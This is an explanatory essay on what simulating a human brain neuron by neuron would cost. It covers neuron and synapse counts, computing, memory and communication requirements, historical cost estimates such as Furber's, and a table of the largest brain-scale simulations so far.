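# What it would cost to simulate a human brain neuron by neuron, and what chance of success would justify it

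## What simulating a brain neuron by neuron involves and what must be paid for

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model copies one brain's neurons and connections closely enough to behave as that brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for it in 2008, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys developments since then. Some researchers hope to learn from such a model how circuits produce perception and memory. Others want to test treatments for brain disease on it, or to build AI systems with an architecture closer to the human brain's.

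Nobody has emulated a human brain. Basic models covering nearly all of an animal's neurons exist for a worm and for the fruit fly. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said that a human emulation was probably a few decades away and would take something like an entire data centre, "plus an unprecedented financial commitment". It gave no figure for that commitment. To estimate the cost, we need to know how many parts a brain has, which kind of model we mean, and what its builders would have to buy.

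### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its branches collect input from other neurons. When the combined input pushes the cell's voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down an output fibre to the cell's synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. There it usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. A neuron-by-neuron model therefore needs a rule for when each neuron fires and a record of which two neurons each synapse joins and how strongly.

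The usual count is 86 billion neurons, from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. They broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons and counted samples. People had believed the older figure of 100 billion for half a century, according to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016).

The newer figure of 86 billion neurons is less solid than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that it comes from four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the true average could plausibly be between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, of five elderly women, gave 61 to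 73 billion by the same method, and nobody has explained the gap. Lent (2025), who helped develop the counting method, defended the figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, and he too recommended caution in using the number.

The dispute over the number of neurons matters little for a cost estimate. Moving from 86 billion to either end of Goriely's interval changes the estimate by 15%, which is small beside the uncertainty in almost every price. The location of the neurons matters more. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex.

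Synapse counts are less certain. The best direct count covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that accounts for most of the brain's volume. For *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), Tang and colleagues took small blocks from the brains of five young men, counted synapses per unit of volume under an electron microscope, and multiplied by the volume of the whole sheet. The average was 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17% across the five men. About two thirds of the variance came from imprecision in the estimate rather than from differences between the men. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2003) gives about 150 trillion.

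AI Impacts, in *Scale of the Human Brain*, found no convincing measurements of the number of synapses outside the neocortex, so it extrapolated. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has roughly 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are proportional to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use. If the neocortex has 140 trillion synapses, the whole brain has 180 to 320 trillion.

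Published estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and much of the spread comes from multiplying by the wrong average. A neocortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, according to BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*. Multiplying that by 100 billion neurons gives 700 trillion, a mistake AI Impacts thinks Wikipedia made. The neocortical figure doesn't fit the whole brain, because most neurons are small cerebellar cells with only a handful of synapses each, though a single Purkinje cell, a large cerebellar neuron, can have 200,000. Each synapse also belongs to two neurons, so *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) halves the product of neurons and connections per neuron to avoid double counting.

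Both the highest and lowest estimates are doubtful. *The Human Connectome*, a 2005 proposal to map the brain's connections, gives 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain but only 10 trillion for the cortex, less than a tenth of what Tang and colleagues counted in the neocortex. The textbook figure of 100 trillion for the whole brain is smaller than their direct count for the neocortex alone. A reasonable working estimate is 200 trillion, accurate to within a factor of about two.

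### Three different goals

People use "simulating a human brain" for at least three things, and the bills differ enormously.

One goal is to match what a brain can do. A program that converses or proves theorems as well as a person meets this goal, even if it copies no neurons. Max Schons, who led the survey of the field, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. An estimate of the computing speed needed for human-level performance applies to this goal, not to the cost of copying a brain.

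Another goal is a brain-scale simulation, which has as many neurons as a brain but isn't wired or tuned to copy a particular one. Such simulations already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Lu and colleagues, who ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. They based the wiring on brain scans that divide the tissue into cubes 3 millimetres across. An average cube holds about two million neurons, so the scans could guide how many connections ran between cubes but not which neuron connected to which. Yamazaki and colleagues had earlier simulated a cerebellum of 68 billion neurons, drawing its connections from statistical distributions. Both groups showed that a supercomputer can run a network this large, though neither simulated a particular person's brain.

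Whole brain emulation is the goal that requires a particular brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none, because it would contain the structure that produced the diary.

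A simulation may not need every synapse. *The Human Connectome* called a map at the level of single neurons unrealistic and perhaps unnecessary, because cognition depends on large populations of cells and no one had seen the loss of a single synapse make a large-scale difference. That is a fair argument about how brains work in general, but it is weaker against emulation, where the copy may have to preserve the differences between one person's synapses and another's. Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough, and every price below depends on the answer.

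### The four items on the bill

The first expense is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people proofread the results. The largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. The process destroys the brain. The microscopes can be reused, but the cost of cutting, imaging and proofreading recurs with every brain copied.

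A map still doesn't show how readily each neuron fires, how strong its synapses are, or how they change. Researchers learn this from functional data, which are recordings of what neurons do. Such data are scarce in people. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes, during operations that the patients needed anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. They propose learning in small animals how structure predicts neurons' behaviour, then applying the rules to larger brains. The project would pay for this work only once if the rules hold from one person to the next, but would have to repeat some of it for each new brain if they vary with genes, age or medication.

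The computer has to store the state of every synapse in memory, update it, and pass spikes between processors fast enough to keep up. For mammal-sized brains, memory and the links between processors now limit simulations more than arithmetic speed does, so an estimate based only on operations per second will leave out much of the machine's cost. Computing is the most obviously recurring cost, because hardware wears out and electricity must be paid for as long as the simulation runs. Running a second emulation alongside the first also requires a second machine, although the brain map can simply be copied.

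Finally, a project must pay staff to combine these parts, for as many years as the work takes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. For illustration, a project that employed 5,000 people for 20 years at $200,000 a year each would spend $20 billion on staff, before buying any equipment. The published price of a map usually includes proofreaders' wages, so adding them again under staff would count them twice.

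### The price per neuron

A simple formula makes these sums comparable:

cost of a component = number of neurons × price per neuron

The price per neuron is the cost of one component (the computer, the map or the measurements) divided by the number of neurons it covers. The figures below are for a whole human brain.

| Price per neuron | Cost for 86 billion neurons | Cost for 73 to 99 billion neurons |
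|---|---|---|
| $100 | $8.6 trillion | $7.3 to $9.9 trillion |
| $1 | $86 billion | $73 to $99 billion |
| 1 cent | $860 million | $730 to $990 million |

Each row prices one component. A map at $1 per neuron costs $86 billion, and the emulation costs that plus everything else.

The definition refers to the price per neuron covered, which can be far lower than the price per neuron measured. If researchers measured a million neurons at $1,000 each and could apply what they learned to all the rest, they would spend $1 billion, or 1.2 cents per neuron covered. Mapping offers no such shortcut, because the project has to trace every neuron in the brain being copied.

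The same formula gives the cost per neuron that a budget allows. A budget of $1 billion divided by 86 billion neurons allows about 1.2 cents per neuron for all the components together. At a wage of $20 an hour, that buys about two seconds of human work, so the project could not include any step that a person has to carry out neuron by neuron. A cost of $100 per neuron would have to fall by a factor of 8,600, or halve about thirteen times, to fit this budget.

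The break-even probability, the lowest chance of success that would justify spending this much, is a separate question. The arithmetic itself can go wrong in three ways.

The formula leaves out fixed costs. A laboratory has to develop its methods and software whether it maps a thousand neurons or a billion, so small projects spread that expense over few cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. The worm has 302 neurons and the fish about 100,000, so the totals come to around $5 million and $10 million. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold while the total cost doubled. Part of that fall came from better technology and part from spreading fixed costs over more neurons, but these two figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

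Many costs also follow something other than the number of neurons. Imaging follows the volume of tissue, while memory follows the number of synapses. A fuller version of the formula would be

cost = F + aN + bS + cV

where F is the fixed cost, N, S and V are the numbers of neurons, synapses and cubic millimetres, and a, b and c are the prices of each. The volume term can be brutal. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has about 14,000 cubic micrometres of tissue for every neuron, against some 400 to 800 in a larval zebrafish. Anyone who carries a zebrafish price straight over to people therefore understates the imaging by a factor of roughly 17 to 35. Even within one human brain, a neuron in the cortex comes with about 35 times as much tissue as one in the cerebellum. As for synapses, $1 billion spread over 200 trillion of them is five dollars per million.

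Prices also change while the work goes on. Suppose the price starts at $1 per neuron and halves every two years, and the project deals with an equal share of the neurons in each of ten years. With a starting price p, a halving time h and a duration T, the average price paid is

p × h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

which here comes to about 28 cents. The bill is then $24 billion, where the table would give $86 billion. These rates are invented, and equipment bought in the first year stays bought at the first year's price. But under them more than half of the money goes on the first fifth of the neurons, and a project that started two years later would pay half as much.

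## How much computation a brain's neurons need

Published estimates of the computing speed needed to reproduce a human brain range from 10^12 (a trillion) to 10^28 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), according to AI Impacts (2015). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition. Most of these estimates come from multiplying the same few quantities, and working through the calculation shows which quantity causes the disagreement.

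### Working the multiplication

When a spike reaches a synapse, the computer has to work out its effect on the receiving neuron. If we call each such arrival an event, the work for the whole brain comes to

neurons × synapses per neuron × events per second × operations per event

The computer must also keep each neuron's voltage up to date between spikes, which adds

neurons × updates per second × operations per update

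The neuron-by-neuron model that needs the least computation is a spiking model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires a pulse at a threshold. The estimate here assumes 86 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses, or about 2,300 synapses per neuron. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith treats 0.1 to 1 spikes per second as the most plausible average rate, and allows 1 to 100 operations each time a spike reaches a synapse. At one spike per second and ten operations per spike, the synapses need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) reproduces a count by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of 5 operations per millisecond for each neuron, which adds only 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

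A compartment model divides each neuron into pieces and computes the voltage in every piece. Modellers usually describe the membrane with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which track how sodium and potassium channels open and close. Izhikevich counts 1,200 operations to solve these equations for one millisecond of activity, and each compartment needs roughly that many. With five compartments per neuron, simulating the neurons alone takes 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

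| Model | Neuron updates | Synaptic events | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| Five compartments per neuron | 5.2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^15 | 5.2 × 10^17 |
| One compartment per synapse | 2.4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

All three rows have the same neurons and the same traffic between them, and differ only in the computation needed to update a neuron. That rises 1,200-fold from the first row to the second and another 460-fold from the second to the third. Synapses account for more than four fifths of the computation in the spiking model and less than half a percent in the five-compartment model.

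Nobody has settled how many compartments a model neuron needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments in an anatomically accurate model.

The total also depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second and estimated that a simple neuron-level model needs about 10^17 operations per second. That assumption accounts for most of the difference between his figure and the 2.4 × 10^15 above.

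The amount of computation depends as much on how the simulator is programmed as on the biology. The figures in the table are for a simulator that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. At ten operations per update, 200 trillion synapses would then take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the table's figure for synapses. A spiking model written this way needs far more arithmetic than a five-compartment model that updates synapses only when spikes arrive.

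A neuron model can behave realistically with little computation. By Izhikevich's count, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduce 19 features of real neurons' firing, while his own two-variable model reproduces 21 with 13 operations per millisecond, 99% fewer than Hodgkin-Huxley needs. However, Zanichelli and colleagues, drawing on later work by Skocik and Long, note that Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when the user wants high accuracy. They give 4 to 40 for the simplest spiking neuron and a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin-Huxley. The advantage of Izhikevich's model may be much smaller, or disappear, when both models have to be equally accurate.

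### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

A model could also include details smaller than compartments, such as chemicals, proteins and single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Each level adds to the one before. Their roadmap gives no computing figure for the two coarsest levels, which treat whole brain regions or mental functions as units, or for the finest, the quantum level.

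| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
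| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes sit | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Positions and speeds of single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

Zanichelli and colleagues take their range for a human brain, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, from levels 3 to 9 of this roadmap. The bottom of the range comes from level 3, which models the brain as 100 million groups of nearly a thousand neurons each, so the roadmap's figures for a neuron-by-neuron simulation start at level 4.

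Even level 4 needs several hundred times as much computation as the spiking model worked out above. The roadmap assumes 10^15 synapses, five times as many as the spiking model, and updates each one a thousand times a second whether or not a spike has arrived. The printed figure of 10^18 looks like a mistake, because the roadmap's own entries (10^15 connections, 10 operations, 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10^19.

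Level 5 has a similar problem. The table lists 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, so 10^15 compartments need 10^21 operations per second. The table's total of 10^22 is right only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations every tenth of a millisecond. An appendix to the roadmap errs in the other direction. It multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,200 operations per millisecond and gives 1.2 × 10^18, apparently omitting the factor of 1,000 that converts milliseconds to seconds.

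The same line of the appendix gives the memory as 1.12 × 10^28 bits. Fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments is 1.12 × 10^17 bits, so the printed figure is 100 billion times too large. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the printed figure as the top of their storage range. For the levels that their FLOP/s range covers, the highest figure in the roadmap's main table is 10^9 terabytes, or about 8 × 10^21 bits.

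In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a model at levels 4 to 6, from spiking neurons down to the chemistry inside compartments. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two others thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably required level 6 or deeper. This is weak evidence, since the roadmap's acknowledgements list only thirteen participants, some of them philosophers or economists. Even if the consensus is right, level 6 would require ten million times the computing speed of level 4.

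Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that some level of the brain can be simulated without modelling the finer details below it. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what it does with its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits, because the details of the currents don't affect the result. If the brain has no such level, and small molecular events keep changing what the larger parts do, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible.

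### Scaling up from one piece of cortex

In 2005 the Swiss institute EPFL and IBM launched the Blue Brain project, which set out to model a column of cortex about 2 millimetres long. The column had 10,000 neurons with detailed shapes and working ion channels, and the project planned to run it in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2.28 billion FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

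Yet in a postscript added in October 2005, Bostrom gave only 2 × 10^19 for the entire brain at this level of detail. He didn't state the number of neurons, but his total implies about 10 billion. That count can't have come from the body of his paper, which uses 100 billion. He had also corrected a correspondent on this point in a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*.

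The most likely explanation is that Bostrom counted columns. Robotic Nation's *Modeling the brain* (2005) gives an estimate by Henry Markram, who led the project, of around a million columns in a human brain. Multiplying a million by 22.8 × 10^12 gives 2.3 × 10^19, close to Bostrom's "circa" 2 × 10^19. At 10,000 neurons per column, a million columns contain 10 billion neurons. If the figure came from this calculation, it covers only the cortex, and it assumes fewer neurons than the 16 billion now counted there.

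Neither total is a good estimate for the whole brain. In the larger one, every tiny cell in the cerebellum gets as much computation as a big, branching cortical neuron. Applying the rate only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 3.6 × 10^19, which leaves out the cerebellum. Both totals are also based on the speed of the project's machine, not on a measurement of how much computation the neurons required.

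### Two disputes over the cost of one neuron

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) estimated a minimum of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain and concluded that computers were unlikely to produce a technological singularity this century. Steven Byrnes, then new to neuroscience, examined the calculation term by term in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021).

| Term in Dettmers's product | Value | Byrnes's response |
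|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | Accepts it |
| Time steps per second | 200 | Accepts it as roughly right |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | Notes a lower estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 but lets it stand |
| Recent time steps considered for each synapse | 5 | Should be about 1 |
| Branches of the neuron's input fibres | 250 | Should be added to the synapses, not multiplied |
| Recent time steps considered for each branch | 5 | Should be about 1 |

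The product is 1.1 × 10^21. Multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, including the many pairs at opposite ends of the neuron. Byrnes objected that a distant branch needs only a summary of activity elsewhere, such as whether a neighbouring branch is spiking. A program would process each synapse, then combine the results branch by branch, so the two numbers should be added rather than multiplied.

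Byrnes had a similar objection to the two factors of five. A simulator stores the neuron's current state, which already reflects what happened earlier, and updates that instead of going back over every combination of past moments. He also cut the total roughly tenfold because most synapses have been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds. Altogether, his corrections reduced it about 50,000-fold. He asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate of the brain's needs, because he was only showing that Dettmers's argument failed. In a note of December 2025, he withdrew many details elsewhere in the post but said he was more confident than ever in this part.

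Byrnes is right about the multiplication in Dettmers's estimate, and his point applies to emulation as well as to AI. Ordinary compartment models already work the way he describes, since each compartment exchanges current only with its neighbours. Dettmers's result is still plausible, though its derivation is faulty. His terms come to 1.25 million operations per second for each synapse, close to the 1.2 million that a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs. A sound calculation with 10,000 such compartments per neuron also gives about 10^21 operations per second for the whole brain.

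Dettmers also considered his figure an underestimate. He said it left out complications such as neurons' ability to learn without firing and to change which genes they use in response to everyday information. Byrnes replied that a complicated mechanism may do a simple job. Neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the circuits the brain uses to make rhythms, but a programmer can make a rhythm by writing a sine function in one line. This is a good reply if the aim is to build an intelligent machine. It is much weaker if the aim is to copy a particular person's brain, because the one-line rhythm may not speed up, falter or respond to a drug as that person's circuit would.

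The second dispute is about an experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They took a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to reach 99% accuracy, and most of them contained about 1,000 artificial units. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. They concluded that the neuron was hard to predict because of how these receptors interact with its branches.

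The number of artificial units is a poor measure of how much computation is needed, so multiplying older estimates by 1,000 would be misleading. Carlsmith thought an estimate based on this network could be about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Spread over 10^11 neurons, that is ten million operations per millisecond for each neuron, or 10,000 for each artificial unit.

The usual objection is that the network imitated a model of a neuron and not a real one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether simulating a real neuron would take more computation or less. It would take more if real neurons do things that the model leaves out, such as storing information through changes in gene activity, and less if much of the model's behaviour makes no difference to the brain, since a simpler rule would then be enough.

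The researchers also didn't test how many detailed neurons it takes to imitate one artificial network, so some of the 1,000 units per neuron may be needed only to translate between two unlike systems. They didn't check whether each neuron still needs that many units when one network imitates many neurons together. And a large pyramidal cell poorly represents the brain's typical neuron, which is a small cerebellar cell.

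### Matching a brain's abilities

Carlsmith's report estimated something different, the computing speed that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He compared this to looking at an old bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

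The method he gave most weight resembles the spiking calculation above. He multiplied spikes by operations per spike, added 100 to a million operations per second per neuron to compute whether it fires, and got 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He judged that learning would probably fit within this range, and that slower or rarer signals in the brain wouldn't add much. The spiking total of 2.4 × 10^15 falls well inside his range. So if a spiking model proved good enough for emulation, copying a brain would need a computing speed similar to this method's estimate for matching its abilities.

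The estimates differ when copying the brain takes more detail than matching its performance. Carlsmith could leave out anything inside a cell that didn't affect its signals to other cells in a way that mattered for performance. He also didn't require the machine to work internally like a brain, so an engineer could replace a whole block of neurons with an efficient program. Bostrom had suggested in 1998 that a module of 1,000 neurons might eventually run on a thousand instructions per neuron per second, in line with an estimate that the roboticist Hans Moravec had based on the retina.

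Image recognition suggests the possible saving. Carlsmith noted that one efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise them. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. That share of the spiking total would be at least 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about two thousand times what the classifier uses. The comparison overstates the possible saving, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because the visual cortex does far more than sort pictures into a thousand categories.

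Artificial networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to a whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith treated as weak evidence that his main range was too low.

An emulation can't use most of these savings, because replacing a block of neurons with an efficient program would discard the connections being copied. Carlsmith's figure covers only the computation needed to run a finished AI, not to train it.

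### Memory and the links between processors

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements of two brain models. One uses the simplest spiking neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and decays after each spike. The other uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, with synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with repeated use. They concluded that simulating a human brain would require a very large cluster of processors, but that the biggest AI systems, such as xAI's Colossus, would be capable of it.

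Neither model includes lasting changes in synapses, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom compare to severe amnesia. Both models also leave out glial cells and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. The estimates exclude the computation needed to fit a model to data before running it, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable figure.

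They worried more about memory than arithmetic. The neurons account for nearly all the arithmetic, but in the five-compartment model they need only about 7 terabytes of memory altogether, if each compartment has four variables of 4 bytes. Storing three such variables for each of 200 trillion synapses takes another 2,400 terabytes, which is nearly all the memory required.

Supercomputers have become less suited to this kind of work because their speed has grown much faster than their memory. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator performed 41 trillion operations per second and had 10 terabytes of memory, about a quarter of a byte for each operation per second. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory, or about three thousandths of a byte for each operation per second. In 1998 Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck, partly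 because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, which is no longer true.

Whether memory or processing speed limits the simulation depends on the model. A machine with 2,400 terabytes of memory and El Capitan's ratio of processing speed to memory would perform about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is over 300 times what the spiking model requires, so most of the machine's processing capacity would go unused, but only about one and a half times what the five-compartment model requires. With one compartment per synapse, the machine would reach its processing limit long before it ran out of memory.

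The memory must be fast as well as large, because the processors have to fetch the data. A simulator that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds must go through its entire memory 10,000 times a second, doing a few operations on each item. The links between chips matter too, because a neuron's targets may be spread over many chips. Zanichelli and colleagues cite growth rates of threefold every two years for peak arithmetic speed, 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for these links. Over a decade these rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold.

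Updating each synapse only when a spike arrives greatly reduces the computation. At one spike per second, the simulator updates each synapse about once a second instead of 10,000 times. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this change to reduce the computing requirement by a few orders of magnitude even in the five-compartment model, whose neurons would still need constant updating. The gain is smaller in dense, busy networks, where keeping track of so many spikes takes substantial computation. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so recalculating its state at each input takes as much work as updating it every 0.1 milliseconds on a fixed clock.

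A project that can't afford a computer fast enough to simulate the brain in real time can run the simulation more slowly. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain time, so a simulation at a tenth of real speed has a slowdown factor of ten. Running slowly doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the computer still has to store the states of all 200 trillion synapses from one moment to the next.

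## What a large enough computer costs

In November 2004 Steve Furber, a computer engineer at the University of Manchester, priced a computer that would simulate a human brain in real time. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004) assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 inputs each, or 10^15 synapses in total. That is five times the 200 trillion assumed for the spiking model above.

### Furber's costing

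| Item | What Furber assumed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10^15 bytes, one per synapse, at $1 for 10 megabytes | $100 million |
| Processing | 10^17 instructions per second, from 10^7 processors at $100 each | $1 billion |
| Communication | 10^5 gigabits per second between 10^5 nodes | No price given |

Memory and processing together cost $1.1 billion, or about 1.1 cents per neuron. For the processing, Furber assumed that 10^16 spikes arrive at synapses every second, ten per synapse, and allowed ten instructions for each arrival. The spiking model above has one fiftieth as many arrivals per second, because it has fewer synapses and a lower firing rate.

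A processor in 2004 ran at about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so ten million of them would have supplied only a tenth of what the simulation needed. Furber's count of ten million assumes processors ten times faster, which he expected within ten years. His total therefore combines memory at 2004 prices with processors from about 2014. A buyer in 2004 would have needed 100 million processors, which would have cost $10 billion and brought the total to about 10 cents per neuron.

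Two other estimates from the time agree with the $10 billion. Furber expected supercomputers capable of 10^15 FLOP/s to cost about $100 million each within five years, so the hundred needed to supply 10^17 FLOP/s would cost about $10 billion. Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of a brain-sized network in October 2005. According to his website, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the run took 50 days on 27 processors. If the work could be divided perfectly, running it in real time would have taken 117 million processors, or about $12 billion at Furber's price.

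Furber's forecast for memory was much too optimistic. He expected the price to fall by a factor of 1,000 over 20 years, from $100 a gigabyte to 10 cents, which would have cut the cost of the 10^15 bytes he needed to $100,000. By 2024 the price of ordinary server memory had fallen only about 30-fold, to roughly $3 a gigabyte. A shortage then pushed prices up severalfold from late 2025. At $10 a gigabyte, the same memory would cost $10 million, 100 times his forecast.

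### Why moving signals can cost more than arithmetic

Furber judged that the communication was manageable if engineers planned it carefully, and left it out of the total. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* priced communication, arithmetic and storage separately. It measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links a computer can follow each second while searching a large network. Following a link resembles passing a spike along a connection in a brain simulation.

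AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication capacity at 18,000 to 640,000 billion traversed edges per second (TEPS). Computers at the time cost about $11,000 per billion TEPS, so a machine with the same capacity would have cost $200 million to $7 billion. Spread over five years, with electricity included, that was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

The same page priced arithmetic at $3 per billion FLOP/s. At that price, the spiking model's 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s would have cost about $7 million. The model also passes 2 × 10^14 spikes across synapses each second. If we count each as one traversed edge, the communication would have cost $2.2 billion, about 300 times as much. AI Impacts warned against adding the two costs, because a computer bought for its communication also does arithmetic.

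This traffic uses network links inefficiently because it consists of many small messages. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports running a human-sized network on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, divided among nearly 300,000 processes. Each process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and the average message was only 357 bytes long. Network links reach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and sending 357 bytes at a time would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

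To fix this, they bundled messages. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, and in this model the average delay was 76 time steps. During that delay, the simulator can collect spikes heading in the same direction and send them together while the processors do other work. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

Even so, the simulation used only about 1% of the arithmetic capacity of the 18,432 nodes it ran on. It sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, compared with a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

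Adding processors doesn't always help either. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, increasing the number of nodes from 2,304 to 9,216 gave 93% of the ideal speed-up. At 18,432 nodes, the figure fell to 71% because each node had too little computing to do while it waited for messages. Buying more of the same hardware may therefore not be enough to reach real-time speed.

### The largest simulations so far

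| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | Spiking | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Simplified spiking | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Spiking | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Fudan University, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
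| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| JUPITER projection, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | JUPITER | Projected, not run |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

None of these networks copies a particular brain's connections, so all the human-sized ones are brain-scale simulations. They differ a good deal in what their builders ran.

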